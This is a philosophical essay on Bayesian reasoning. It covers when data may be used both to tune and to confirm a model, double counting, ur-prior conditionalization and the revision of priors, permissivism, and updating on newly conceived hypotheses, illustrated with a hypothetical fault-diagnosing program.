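The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to fix a general theory's free parameters support the resulting version over other versions, but don't support the general theory itself. Only *use-novel* data, which played no part in fixing the parameters, can do that. A standard example is the apparent backward motion of the planets. It follows from the basic geometry of Copernicus's system, whereas Ptolemy's astronomy needed adjusting to fit it, so it seems to support only Copernicus's theory.

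Many climate scientists accept a similar rule. They are unsure how strongly aerosols, small particles in the air, cool the planet, so they often choose the value that best fits past temperatures. Several have written that the fit then gives no reason for confidence in the model. Steele and Werndl argue that this is a mistake by Bayesian standards. The likelihood of a general model is the average of the likelihoods of its versions, weighted by their prior probabilities. One update can therefore favour some versions over others and one general model over another.

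The coin example shows how this differs from double counting. Suppose one hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the other is that it has an unknown bias, with every value equally plausible. A particular sequence of nine heads and one tail has a probability of 1/1,024 under the first hypothesis and 1/110 under the second, averaged over all possible biases. The tosses therefore favour the unknown bias by about 9 to 1, and the same update makes values near 0.9 the most probable. An analyst who first updated the biases to Beta(10, 2) and then averaged with those weights would be double counting, and would get a ratio of 28 to 1. The statistician Murray Aitkin proposed comparing models by averaging over the posterior in this way, and Robert (2011), in *Error and Inference*, lists double use of the data among the main criticisms of his approach.

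Steele and Werndl find legitimate tuning of this sort in a 2002 climate study by Harvey and Kaufmann. The study used temperature records from the past two and a half centuries to compare models with both natural and human influences against models with only human ones. The records halved the range of plausible values for the aerosol effect. They also favoured the models with natural influences, since all of the best-fitting versions included them.

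Worrall's rule does hold in some special cases. *Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl 2016) compares two equations that allow for no error, each with three unknown constants. Three data points fix the constants in both equations, leaving one version of each. If all versions were equally probable beforehand, the two equations remain equally probable, and it takes a fourth point to decide between them. One equation correctly predicts a value of 10 at that point, while the other predicts about 11.1. When models allow for random error, as most scientific models do, the data rarely divide so neatly into points that fix the constants and points that test the model.

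I would add one thing to the Bayesian defence of tuning: it depends on priors that don't already include the data.

 

Steele and Werndl acknowledge that if modellers thought a model plausible because it matched the temperature record, they can't use the record to support it again. Worrall's rule is too strict as a general principle, but it is a sensible precaution when nobody can say how much the record influenced the choice of models.

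### A test for double counting

The test for double counting is whether one joint probability model, specified without using the data, yields the reasoner's posterior. Such a model gives a probability to every combination of hypothesis and data, and the reasoner then conditions on the data it received. Data splitting and Darnieder's correction both pass this test. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) argues that estimating a hyperparameter from the data and then updating on the same data fails it.

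The pump program's credence of 0.941 could have come from a prior of 0.8 and a single update, so we also need to ask what the program would have concluded from other data. If the light had stayed off, a program with that prior would have gone to 0.5, whereas the double-counting program would have gone to 0.059. With the program's likelihoods, no prior gives both 0.941 and 0.059 after a single update. A joint model could match both results only by making the light more reliable than those likelihoods imply, for example by giving it a probability of 0.94 of coming on if the pump is faulty and 0.06 if it is sound.

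Some replacements of a prior pass the test. When the engineer corrects a mistyped prior of 0.5 to 0.05 and reruns the program on the same light, the credence in a fault comes out at 0.17. The light has counted only once, because the correction did not depend on it. A program fails the test if it adopts a prior of 0.7 because the light came on. The case is harder to judge when someone thinks of a good argument for a new prior only after seeing the results, because they have to work out whether the argument would have persuaded them without those results. In the passage Mayo quotes, David Cox warns that such changes can make even very surprising effects seem plausible after the fact.

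## Ur-priors: a fixed standard behind every state of belief

A reasoner could guard against double counting by keeping an *ur-prior*, a standard with no evidence built in, and working out all its beliefs from that. *Ur-prior conditionalization* is the rule that a reasoner's credence in any claim H should be

cr(H) = up(H | E)

where up is the ur-prior and E is all the evidence the reasoner has now.

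Ordinary conditionalization starts from the reasoner's most recent credences and updates them on the newest piece of evidence. The ur-prior rule starts from the ur-prior each time and conditions on all the evidence the reasoner has. If the pump program's ur-prior gives a fault a probability of 0.5, with the usual likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, then seeing the light on raises that probability to 0.8 under either rule. The two rules give different results when the reasoner makes a mistake, loses evidence or changes its ur-prior.

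Versions of the rule go back to the 1950s. Rudolf Carnap hoped that logic would supply a single function linking evidence to credence, so that any two rational people with the same evidence must agree. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, describes how Carnap came to accept that the known principles of logic permit many such functions, but kept hoping that logic would one day single one out. Carnap later called a reasoner's function a "credibility function" and thought that imagining the design of a robot could help in finding the rules for it. David Lewis required a reasoner's initial credence function to respect known chances. Isaac Levi used a similar function but held that a reasoner may revise it.

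### Errors, simplicity and Mercury's orbit

Meacham lists eight complaints about conditionalization that might lead someone to adopt the ur-prior rule, one of which is about mistakes. In the earlier example, a bug moved the pump program's probability of a fault to 0.6 when it detected the light. A second report then arrived that was twice as probable if the pump was faulty. Without the bug, the program would have reached 0.89.

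No reading of conditionalization yields the result we want, a credence of 0.89. If the rule applies only to the credences held just before the second report, it requires 0.75. If it applies to the credences held at every earlier time, it requires both 0.75, because of what the program believed after the bug, and 0.89, because of what it believed before, and the program can't satisfy both. A weaker reading forbids only the combination of having held 0.6 and not moving to 0.75. But the program can't change the fact that it held 0.6, so it can comply only by moving to 0.75. The ur-prior rule doesn't use the mistaken 0.6. Under that rule, the program starts with even odds, multiplies by four for the light and by two for the report, and gets eight to one, or 0.89.

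Another complaint concerns a reasoner who comes to care less about simplicity. Suppose its ur-prior gives 0.7 to the simple theory and 0.3 to a rival that unifies more phenomena. An experiment then favours the simple theory by three to one, which raises the reasoner's credence in it to 0.875. Later, with no new evidence, the reasoner decides that 0.4 and 0.6 would have been better starting values. Conditionalization would keep its credence at 0.875, but if the ur-prior can change, the reasoner may apply the new one to the same experiment and lower its credence to 0.67. The experiment keeps its full weight and still counts only once, provided that its result didn't prompt the change of mind about simplicity. Most changes of opinion without new evidence would still be forbidden, because they don't come from a change in what the reasoner finds plausible apart from the evidence.

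The *problem of old evidence* is that if evidence supports a theory only by raising one's credence in it, then nothing a reasoner already knows can support any theory, because conditionalizing on something already certain changes nothing. For example, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. When Einstein found that general relativity did explain it, he took this to be powerful support for the theory, even though he was already certain of the facts about the orbit.

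Part of the puzzle is why Einstein's credence should have risen when he made the discovery. Meacham thinks this raises no new difficulty for conditionalization. The theory may have been new to Einstein, he may have failed to take the orbit into account properly before, or he may have just worked out a logical consequence, which Bayesian theory unrealistically assumes everyone already knows. It is harder to explain how the orbit can still support the theory today, when every physicist knows about it.

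One answer is to ask what a physicist would believe without knowing about the orbit. Meacham borrows a counterexample to this test from Patrick Maher. An author knows that her work is popular and takes this as a sign that it is important. If she didn't know it was popular, she would not think popularity was a sign of importance. The test therefore implies, contrary to her own view, that her work's popularity is not evidence of its importance.

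Another answer is to measure support using the credences the reasoner had just before learning the evidence. Support then depends on the order in which the reasoner learns things. Suppose the hypothesis is that at least one of two alarms has rung. The first alarm the reasoner hears makes the hypothesis certain, so the second adds nothing, although both plainly support it. Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson avoid this by using credences from before the reasoner had any of the relevant evidence, then adding whatever background information is taken for granted in the context. Their method works in nearly every case, but it fails for a reasoner that had the evidence from the start, such as a robot switched on with facts already in its memory.

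Under an ur-prior up, evidence E supports hypothesis H, given background B, if up(H | B and E) is greater than up(H | B). The reasoner doesn't need to have had any earlier credences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ur-prior gives general relativity a probability of 0.1, and that Mercury's orbit has a probability of 1 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. The orbit then raises the theory's probability from 0.1 to 0.36, however long the reasoner has known about the orbit.

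The other complaints concern violations of further norms, forgotten evidence, beliefs about what time it is, newly conceived theories, and the need to say who counts as the same reasoner over time. If someone learns that a fair coin landed heads and then forgets it, conditionalization requires them to stay certain of heads, whereas the ur-prior rule returns their credence to 0.5. That seems right for the person who forgot. A possible drawback is that a program that deletes its own records also complies with the rule, as long as its credences match whatever evidence is left. Designers who want it to keep its data need a reason beyond the rule itself. Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that the prospects for justifying the rule by appeal to accuracy are bleak.

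### What an ur-prior could be

Whether a reasoner can revise its ur-prior depends on what an ur-prior is, and Meacham distinguishes three readings. It might be the credences the reasoner actually started with. It might be any function that, when conditioned on the evidence the reasoner has at a time, gives the reasoner's credences at that time, for every time in its history. Or it might represent the reasoner's current evidential standards, its views on which evidence supports which claims.

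Each reading has a "bare" version, which puts no further constraints on the ur-prior, and a "loaded" version, which requires the ur-prior to satisfy all other norms of rationality. One candidate norm is Lewis's Principal Principle, which roughly requires credences to match known chances.

| Reading | Can the ur-prior change? | Bare version | Loaded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial credences | No | The reasoner can undo later errors but keeps its starting point | The reasoner corrects a starting point that breaks a norm |
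| Any function that fits the history | No | No revision, even after an error | The same, and the function must also satisfy the norms |
| Evidential standards | Yes | A change is a free choice | A change is a correction if the old standards broke a norm, and otherwise a free choice |

Suppose the pump program knew from the start that the chance of a fault was 0.1, but still had an initial credence of 0.5. If its ur-prior is its initial credences, it must raise its credence in a fault to 0.8 when the light comes on. The loaded version instead uses the rational function closest to those credences. If that function keeps the likelihoods and sets the prior at 0.1, the program's credence becomes 0.31. This replaces the original prior, but only to correct it, and the reason for the correction doesn't depend on whether the light came on.

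Reading the ur-prior as any function that fits the history adds the fewest commitments to standard Bayesianism. This reading handles forgetting and beliefs about the time, and Meacham considers even its bare version strictly better than conditionalization, assuming that reasoners have no evidence when they come into existence. But it can't help a reasoner repair mistakes. Before the light came on, the buggy program's credences implied a credence of 0.8 in a fault given the light, but after the light came on, its credence in a fault was 0.6. No function fits both, so nothing the program does next can satisfy the rule.

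Evidential standards are part of the reasoner's present state of mind, so they can change. Meacham leaves open whether they consist of the reasoner's dispositions to form beliefs, its intentions, its views about what it ought to believe, or a separate basic attitude. For a program, dispositions are the obvious choice, but they make the bare version of the rule empty. If a bug disposed a program to adopt a credence of 0.6, that credence would fit its standards, and the program would comply with the rule perfectly. We would need further norms to count this as an error.

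Meacham favours the loaded version of evidential standards, the only one of the six that deals with all eight complaints. It lets a reasoner correct updating errors and violations of other norms, and rethink how much simplicity matters. Meacham acknowledges that it also has drawbacks, since it requires an account of what evidential standards are and a way to measure which rational function comes closest to a flawed set of them.

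Ties also cause a problem. Suppose the program's standards are flawed and two repairs are equally close, one with a prior of 0.4 and the other 0.6. After seeing the light, the program would go to 0.73 with the first repair and 0.86 with the second. Ideally, the rule would require the program to pick one repair and keep to it, allow it to still comply after a lapse, and favor neither repair. Meacham shows that no version of the rule can do all three. One of the two versions he considers acceptable would let the program alternate between 0.73 and 0.86 while its evidence stayed the same.

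The rule doesn't cover changes in the standards themselves, which is its largest gap for anyone who wants to know when a reasoner may replace its prior. Meacham replies that there may be no norms for such changes, or that they belong to another part of the theory. Either reply is enough to defend the rule but doesn't help a reasoner judge whether a particular change was legitimate.

Whether a change of prior counts as a correction depends on how demanding the norms are. Beddor describes Ira, who is certain from the outset that the moon is made of green cheese. His credences are coherent, so a norm that requires only coherence doesn't rule them out. A norm against being certain of anything that isn't a necessary truth would rule them out, but it would still allow a credence of 0.99 in the same claim. At the other extreme, Beddor argues, a norm of spreading credence evenly over all hypotheses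 would stop anyone from learning that the next emerald will probably be green. Beddor instead proposes that an ur-prior is justified if it is reliably accurate across relevantly similar situations. Whether an ur-prior is justified would then depend partly on what the world is like, so a reasoner could have a bad one and be unable to detect this by reflection.

### Levi on revising commitments

Levi says more than Meacham about reasons for changing the standard. His counterpart to the ur-prior is a *confirmational commitment*, a rule that assigns a state of credence to every body of evidence the reasoner might have. That state can be a single probability function or a set of functions, all of which the reasoner considers permissible.

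Levi distinguishes two requirements that people often conflate, one on a reasoner's commitment at any one time and one on how credences change over time. The commitment should satisfy conditionalization, meaning that the response it assigns to E and F together is the response it assigns to E, conditioned on F. Credences should therefore change by conditionalization over time only if the commitment stays the same. Levi accepts the requirement on commitments but denies that rationality requires anyone to keep the same one. *Degrees of Belief* (Levi 2005) equates an account of when to revise a commitment with an account of when to change the priors used in Bayesian updating.

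Levi's main argument is against subjective Bayesians who think that many priors are rational but that each person must keep their own. On their view, two people may start with different priors and accept that both are equally rational, yet neither may ever change theirs. Levi calls this policy "confirmational tenacity" and finds it untenable. If logic picked out one prior for everyone, there would be a reason never to change it. But if many priors are rational, it is hard to see why people should always keep the one they happened to start with.

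Levi recommends inertia instead of tenacity. A reasoner needs no justification for keeping a commitment, but does need a good reason to change it. He describes two kinds of reason, one of which is cooperation. If a program with a prior of 0.5 and another with a prior of 0.7 want to investigate a pump together, they should begin by treating both priors, and every value between them, as permissible. After they see the light, their shared credence in a fault ranges from 0.8 to 0.9.

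The other kind of reason is that a commitment may be too weak for an experiment to settle anything. Levi's reasoner rejects a hypothesis when its probability falls below a threshold, which depends on how informative the rejection would be and how bold the reasoner is. If several priors are permissible, the probability must fall below the threshold under all of them. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 for both "faulty" and "sound". A program that permits every prior strictly between 0 and 1 will never reject "sound", however many lights come on, because some permitted prior will always keep its probability above 0.3. Levi would narrow the set to the priors under which neither hypothesis is rejected in advance, here those from 0.3 to 0.7. After one light, the probability that the pump is sound lies between 0.10 and 0.37, so the program still can't reject either hypothesis. After a second, independent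 light, it is at most 0.13, and the program can reject "sound".

Both are good reasons for changing a prior, even if the reasoner has found no error in it. But they apply when preparing an inquiry, and Levi insists that narrowing the set should not prejudge the result. Neither would justify the program moving from 0.5 to 0.7 because the light had come on. Levi describes his proposals as fragments of an account.

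### Hedden on past priors

A more radical view gives past priors no authority. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden holds that, when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between a person today and the same person yesterday is not importantly different from the relation between two people. In *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of Hedden's book, Lenman gives its two central claims: all requirements of rationality apply at a single time, and a reasoner should treat facts about its own attitudes at other times as it treats facts about other people's attitudes.

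Conditionalization conflicts with the first of these claims because it makes today's credences depend on yesterday's. Part of Hedden's case rests on puzzles about personal identity. If two people with different credences fused into one, for example, it is unclear whose old credences the resulting person should update. This is a thought experiment for people, but engineers can copy a program, let the copies learn separately and try to combine them. The ur-prior rule avoids the puzzle if the ur-prior is the reasoner's present evidential standards, because it then needs only those standards and the current evidence.

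On Hedden's view, the pump program does nothing wrong merely by having a different prior today from the one it had yesterday. Pettigrew (2020), in *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, distinguishes two senses in which credences can be rational. In the first, the reasoner must have started from a rational prior and updated it properly. In the second, it is enough that some rational prior would lead to those credences on the present evidence. A credence of 0.9 is therefore rational in the second sense as long as 0.7 would have been a rational prior, whether or not the program ever held that prior.

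The obvious objection is that this ignores how the reasoner reached the belief. In *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, Woodard imagines Whimsical Wendy, who jumps at random to the one belief that the evidence supports, and Careful Cal, who reasons thoughtfully but reaches the wrong one. If only the present moment counts, Wendy is fully rational and Cal is not. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden allows that there may be requirements on reasoning, so long as they derive from more fundamental requirements that apply at a single moment. That could explain why we criticise Wendy, who probably lacks any general disposition to follow the evidence, but her belief would still count as the rational one.

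### One right response or several?

Whether Hedden's reasoner could change its prior every morning depends on how many responses the evidence permits. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence never permits more than one attitude to a claim, and *permissivism* is the view that it sometimes does. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* calls any claim and body of evidence for which several attitudes are rational a "permissive case", so a single such case would refute uniqueness.

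If uniqueness is true, there is only one right set of standards, so every legitimate revision of an ur-prior is a correction. According to Meacham, Hedden accepts uniqueness, so his reasoner isn't free to pick a new prior each day, even though its old prior doesn't bind it. The tie problem also disappears, because there is only one rational function to move to. But uniqueness doesn't make corrections easier to identify. As Meacham points out, one can assert that there is a single best function without providing it. The pump program might be correcting an error or making one when it moves from 0.5 to 0.7.

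Seeing the light does not help settle this. The program's ur-prior already specifies a response of 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. When the light comes on, the program learns which response to use, not that either was wrong. The light could discredit the ur-prior only if someone found 0.8 an unacceptable response to it, and that person could have objected before the light came on.

Permissivism allows changes that are not corrections, which exposes it to Roger White's arbitrariness objection. Ye (2019) illustrates the objection with a case where the evidence permits believing either that a defendant is guilty or that he is not. Suppose you hold one of these beliefs and know that the other is equally rational. You can't say you are keeping yours because it is more rational. You might keep it because you are used to it, sleep better or tossed a coin, but those seem terrible reasons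 for a belief. Similarly, if 0.5 and 0.7 are both rational priors, the pump program might as well toss a coin to choose between 0.8 and 0.9.

A common reply, associated with Miriam Schoenfield, appeals to the reasoner's own epistemic standards. By the standards of a program with a credence of 0.8, moving to 0.9 would make it less accurate on average, so it has a reason not to toss the coin. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this reply doesn't resolve the problem. One difficulty is that the same objection applies to the standards. A credence of 0.9 is also best by the standards of the program that holds it, and if both sets of standards are rational, the first program has no basis for treating its own as better.

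Levi's principle of inertia suggests a different answer. A reasoner with no particular reason to doubt a commitment may keep it, and the fact that other commitments are permissible is not a reason for doubt. The risk is bootstrapping, where merely having a belief gives you a reason to keep it. Levi can avoid this by saying that the reasoner needs no reason to keep a commitment, but that will not satisfy anyone who thinks that keeping a belief and changing it need equally good reasons. *Dynamic Permissivism* goes further in the same direction. It replaces norms that tie a reasoner's state directly to its evidence with norms for how the reasoner considers matters and updates its beliefs. A coin toss could then be a bad way to change one's mind even if a more careful reasoner might hold the resulting belief.

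Woodard asks more specifically why changing one's mind repeatedly seems so much worse than doing it once. In Woodard's example, Fran and Tom have the same evidence about how the aviator Amelia Earhart died, and neither gains or loses any. Tom believes for the first half of June that she died in a plane crash, then reconsiders and believes for the second half that she died in Japanese captivity. Fran also reassesses the evidence and changes her mind, but every day.

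Woodard's explanation is that Fran does gain another kind of evidence, about herself. Each reversal suggests that she is unreliable on this question and that her next conclusion won't last. By the end of the month she should expect to disagree tomorrow with whatever she believes today, so she ought to suspend judgment. Tom has reversed himself only once, which isn't enough to show that he is unreliable. He may also have good reason to think his second look was more careful than his first. Woodard is inclined to allow people "one free pass", and more where the evidence is complicated enough to make another look worthwhile.

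Uniqueness alone does not explain the difference. If the only rational response to the evidence about Earhart is to suspend judgment, then Tom and Fran are both wrong on every day of the month, yet Fran still seems worse. Woodard's account is compatible with both uniqueness and its denial. It also fits the ur-prior rule, because a record of one's own reversals is evidence and can go into E. A program that logs its changes of prior would have a better record of its reversals than most people have of theirs, and after enough reversals it should trust its latest prior less.

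This answers the worry that permissivism would let a reasoner switch as often as it liked, but it doesn't rule out switching once. Woodard allows that one switch to someone who has reconsidered the evidence, and she treats jumping to a new view without reasoning as a separate fault. A program that moves from 0.5 to 0.7 after seeing the light would therefore need some reasoning in favour of 0.7, and that reasoning could not include the light without counting it twice.

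## Hypotheses the reasoner had not thought of

So far the reasoner has had a fixed list of hypotheses and has changed only their probabilities. But reasoners also think of new hypotheses, which philosophers call *awareness growth*. This is the most widely accepted reason for adopting a new prior. Even someone who thinks a reasoner must never overrule its prior can accept this reason, because the old prior did not assign a probability to the new hypothesis.

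### Why conditionalization gives no answer

Conditionalization applies when a reasoner already has a credence in a claim and then learns that the claim is true. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, divide the rule into two parts: the reasoner becomes certain of what it has learned, and it leaves all credences conditional on that unchanged. Neither part helps when an engineer mentions a fault that the pump program had no way of representing, because the program has only gained a new possibility to consider and has not learned that any claim is true.

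The program also cannot add the new hypothesis and wait for evidence. Suppose it knows that the pump is faulty, and it assigns credences of 0.6 to a worn bearing, 0.3 to a blocked inlet and 0.1 to a bent shaft. These add up to 1, so it could only give a leaking seal a credence of 0, and conditionalization would keep it there. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that physicists in this position would have had to keep their credence in general relativity at 0 whatever they observed.

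Keeping the old credences is also a mistake in itself. They make 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 fair prices for bets that each pay 1 if the corresponding old hypothesis is true. If the program buys all three bets, it breaks even when one of those hypotheses is true and loses 1 when the seal is leaking. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* uses an argument of this kind, which goes back to Abner Shimony. It is weaker than the sure-loss argument because the program only risks a loss, but with no chance of a gain, the program still has a reason to change its credences.

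Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) note in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that no Bayesian can start with every hypothesis, even in theory, so a reasoner cannot avoid the problem that way. A more modest remedy is to reserve some credence for a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that amounts to "none of the above". But it is hard to say how probable the warning light would be if the fault were something nobody had thought of. Romanovskiy argues that a catch-all should have neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood.

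The problem is easier for those who accept uniqueness, the view that the evidence always determines a single rational set of credences. On this view, the reasoner can adopt the set that is right for the longer list of hypotheses, and its old credences don't matter. Everyone else needs to know how the old credences bear on the new ones.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed the best-known rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). When a reasoner becomes aware of new possibilities, the probabilities of the old ones should stay in the same ratios to each other. The pump program can comply in two ways.

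| Fault | Before | Leaking seal given 0.2 | Leaking seal given 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Blocked inlet | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Bent shaft | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Leaking seal | – | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A worn bearing remains twice as probable as a blocked inlet and six times as probable as a bent shaft. Conditionalization removes possibilities and scales up the rest, and this rule does the reverse. If the program later rules out a leaking seal, conditionalization restores the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new hypothesis should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) try to narrow this gap with a further assumption in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*.

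Adding a leaking seal is an *expansion*, because the new possibility lies outside the old ones. In a *refinement*, the reasoner splits an old possibility, for example by distinguishing bearings worn by age from bearings worn by poor lubrication. The philosopher Richard Bradley, who defends a general version of the rule, would have the program keep its credence of 0.6 in a worn bearing and divide it between the two kinds of wear. On his view, a reasoner has no reason to change its credence in a broad possibility merely because it had described that possibility too coarsely.

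### Where the ratios should change

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) tests the rule on two cases. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

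"Bob" and "a tenant" had the same probability before, so the rule requires them to have the same probability now. The other tenant must then have probability zero. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let the probability of "a tenant" rise. If you considered all three people equally likely, that probability would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

In the second case, you are about to see a fair ten pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same as before, with heads in place of the landlord, the lion in place of Bob, and tails in place of "a tenant". But here heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each, and only your credence in the lion should fall.

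Steele and Stefánsson proposed applying the rule only to pairs of old claims that the new possibilities don't discriminate between. Mahtani shows that this restricted rule gives the wrong answer about the coin. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the rule keeps their probabilities equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads and the lion get 0.45 each, and the reasoner gives tails a probability of 0.55 even though the coin is fair.

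Because the two cases are formally alike, no rule that uses only the old credences and the logical relations between the claims can get both right. Mahtani's explanation is that people already have dispositions towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend who knew the flat well would be astonished. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates revising the set of possibilities from assigning credences to them, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second.

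Steele and Stefánsson give another kind of counterexample, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they might be planning your birthday party. An affair should now seem less probable relative to them being just warm friends, but the rule would keep the ratio of those two probabilities the same.

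The same can happen in a refinement. You think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that its language could be simple or difficult. You know that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, and you associate simple language with thrillers. Suppose simple language has a probability of 0.8, and a thriller has a probability of 0.7 given simple language and 0.3 given difficult language. Your credence in a thriller should then rise from 0.5 to 0.62.

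A defender of the rule could split each case into two events, first a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios and then an ordinary change of mind. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second event would have no cause, since nothing further happens to the reasoner. This seems right for the birthday party, where hearing the suggestion changes your mind. Romanovskiy also accepts that the rule has exceptions but reasonably keeps it as one part of a general procedure for revising credences. The pump program, for example, has no reason to think that a possible leaking seal is relevant to bearings and inlets, so it should keep their ratio.

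### What the arguments for conditionalization support

Pettigrew tries extending six arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth, three about practical gains and losses and three about accuracy. All six support the same response to evidence, but they support different norms for awareness growth.

| Argument for conditionalization | Norm for awareness growth |
|---|---|
| The prior expects a plan to conditionalize to do best | Anything goes |
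| Any other pairing of prior and plan is open to a sure loss, or is less accurate in every case | The prior must be an average of the credences the reasoner might adopt |
| Once the evidence is in, the prior expects the conditionalized credences to do best | Keep the old credences in a refinement; anything goes in an expansion |

The first type of argument fails because it requires the reasoner to calculate how well a plan will do. A reasoner can list the evidence it might receive, but it can't list hypotheses it hasn't yet thought of, because listing them would require thinking of them.

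The second type yields a norm that rules out almost nothing. Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that Jan is on the political left. You would lower it to 5/12 if you came to distinguish two kinds of left-winger, and raise it to 7/12 if you came to distinguish two kinds of right-winger. There is no obvious reason for either change, but the norm allows both because they average to 1/2.

Pettigrew thinks the third type is too strict about refinements. Say you have no information about Jan and give 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew considers it reasonable to give each of the four positions 1/4, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal to 1/2. This is debatable, because if someone then told you about nine varieties of conservative, the same reasoning would make Jan a conservative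 with probability 9/12, although you would have learned only some names.

Pettigrew argues that the strict argument uses the prior to judge its possible successors, so it has force only for a reasoner who still accepts the prior. After awareness growth, the reasoner often no longer does. Typically, it realises that if it had known of the new possibility at the outset, it would have started with a different ur-prior and would now have different credences. Usually this affects only some of its opinions. For example, discovering a new political position may unsettle your opinions about Jan without changing your opinion of how many white rhinos are left.

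On this view, no norm determines when a reasoner should abandon its prior. Pettigrew allows that ordinary evidence can also lead a reasoner to do so, though much less often, because the reasoner has usually considered that evidence in advance. The reasoner may then choose another rational prior and condition it on all its evidence. In Schipper's (2025) more regulated version, an agent has degrees of confidence in several priors and relies on the one it trusts most. Becoming aware of something new changes those degrees of confidence, which can lead the agent to abandon the prior it was using.

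One objection to such switches is that some single credence, kept throughout, would have been more accurate. Suppose the pump program has a credence of 0.5 in a fault and later, without new evidence, moves to 0.7. Its squared errors at the two times total 0.34 if the pump is faulty and 0.74 if it is sound. Holding 0.6 throughout would have given lower totals, 0.32 and 0.72. Pettigrew replies that by the later time the program cannot change its earlier credence. It can only stay at 0.5 or move, and neither is certain to be more accurate.

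That answers the charge that switching must be irrational, but if evidence prompted the switch, the charge of double counting remains.

### Scoring a late hypothesis on old data

A newly conceived hypothesis raises the same worry, because people often invent hypotheses to fit data they have already seen. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed an *open-minded Bayesianism* that says how to bring such a hypothesis in. Sterkenburg and de Heide examine several versions of it. In the "silent" version, the reasoner has no catch-all and simply gives the newcomer whatever posterior it likes, keeping the ratios among the old hypotheses. In the "hybrid" version, the reasoner starts with a catch-all and ignores it while updating. When a new hypothesis arrives, the reasoner:

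1. takes a prior for it out of the catch-all's share;
2. works out how probable the hypothesis makes all the data so far;
3. recalculates every posterior as if the hypothesis had been on the list from the start.

Old evidence can therefore support a new theory, as Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. But the procedure also favours hypotheses tailored to the data. Suppose a coin is fair, "fair" is the only hypothesis on the list, and the reasoner has seen ten tosses. Somebody now proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence and will land heads next time with probability 0.9. The reasoner is sceptical and gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.01, against 0.99 for a fair coin. The new hypothesis gives the ten tosses a probability of 1, while a fair coin gives them 1/1,024. The new hypothesis therefore has a posterior of 0.91, and the reasoner's probability for heads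 on the next toss rises from 0.5 to about 0.86.

One such error would do no lasting harm, since later tosses would expose the false hypothesis. But Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an endless series of these errors can do permanent harm. If a standard Bayesian has the true hypothesis on its list, then with probability 1 its predictions for the next outcome converge to the true probabilities. The hybrid reasoner has no such guarantee, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

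In the counterexample, successive new hypotheses get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the catch-all's remaining prior, so the total never exceeds what was in reserve. Each one fits all the past data perfectly and makes a biased prediction about the next toss. The older hypotheses fit worse with every toss, so waiting a little longer before each new proposal makes up for its smaller prior. Every new hypothesis then takes most of the posterior when it is proposed, and the reasoner's predictions keep being wrong. The danger here is that later hypotheses get too much probability, whereas the philosopher John Earman had worried that later theories would get priors too small to give them a chance.

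The guarantee survives if only finitely many hypotheses ever arrive. Sterkenburg and de Heide also concede that a real inquirer would be unlikely to keep accepting new hypotheses when the existing ones fit well. But the inquirer doesn't know whether the true hypothesis is already on the list, so it can't know when to stop accepting new ones.

Their remedy is a *forward-looking* version that changes the second step. The reasoner treats the new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past data the same probability as the reasoner's own successive predictions did. In the coin example, the new hypothesis then enters with a posterior of 0.01, equal to its prior, and can gain credence only by predicting later tosses well. Because the catch-all's reserve is limited, this restores the guarantee for next-outcome predictions, however people generate the new hypotheses. Whether the guarantee extends to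 predictions about the whole future is an open question.

Under this rule, old evidence cannot support new theories at all, so general relativity would have got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. That is too strict for a theory that explains old data it was not designed to fit, but it is a good precaution for a program that generates large numbers of hypotheses by searching its own data.

### The aliens example

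The dispute over dynomight's aliens example is about whether a reasoner may split its hypotheses after seeing the data. A model with two hypotheses, aliens and no aliens, left the credence in aliens at 50%. A finer model split each hypothesis in two, with prior probabilities of 41% for no aliens and reliable witnesses, 9% for no aliens and people who hallucinate evidence, 49% for aliens who leave obvious traces, and 1% for aliens who permit only bad footage. Only the second and fourth of these fit the grainy evidence we have, so the credence in aliens fell to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

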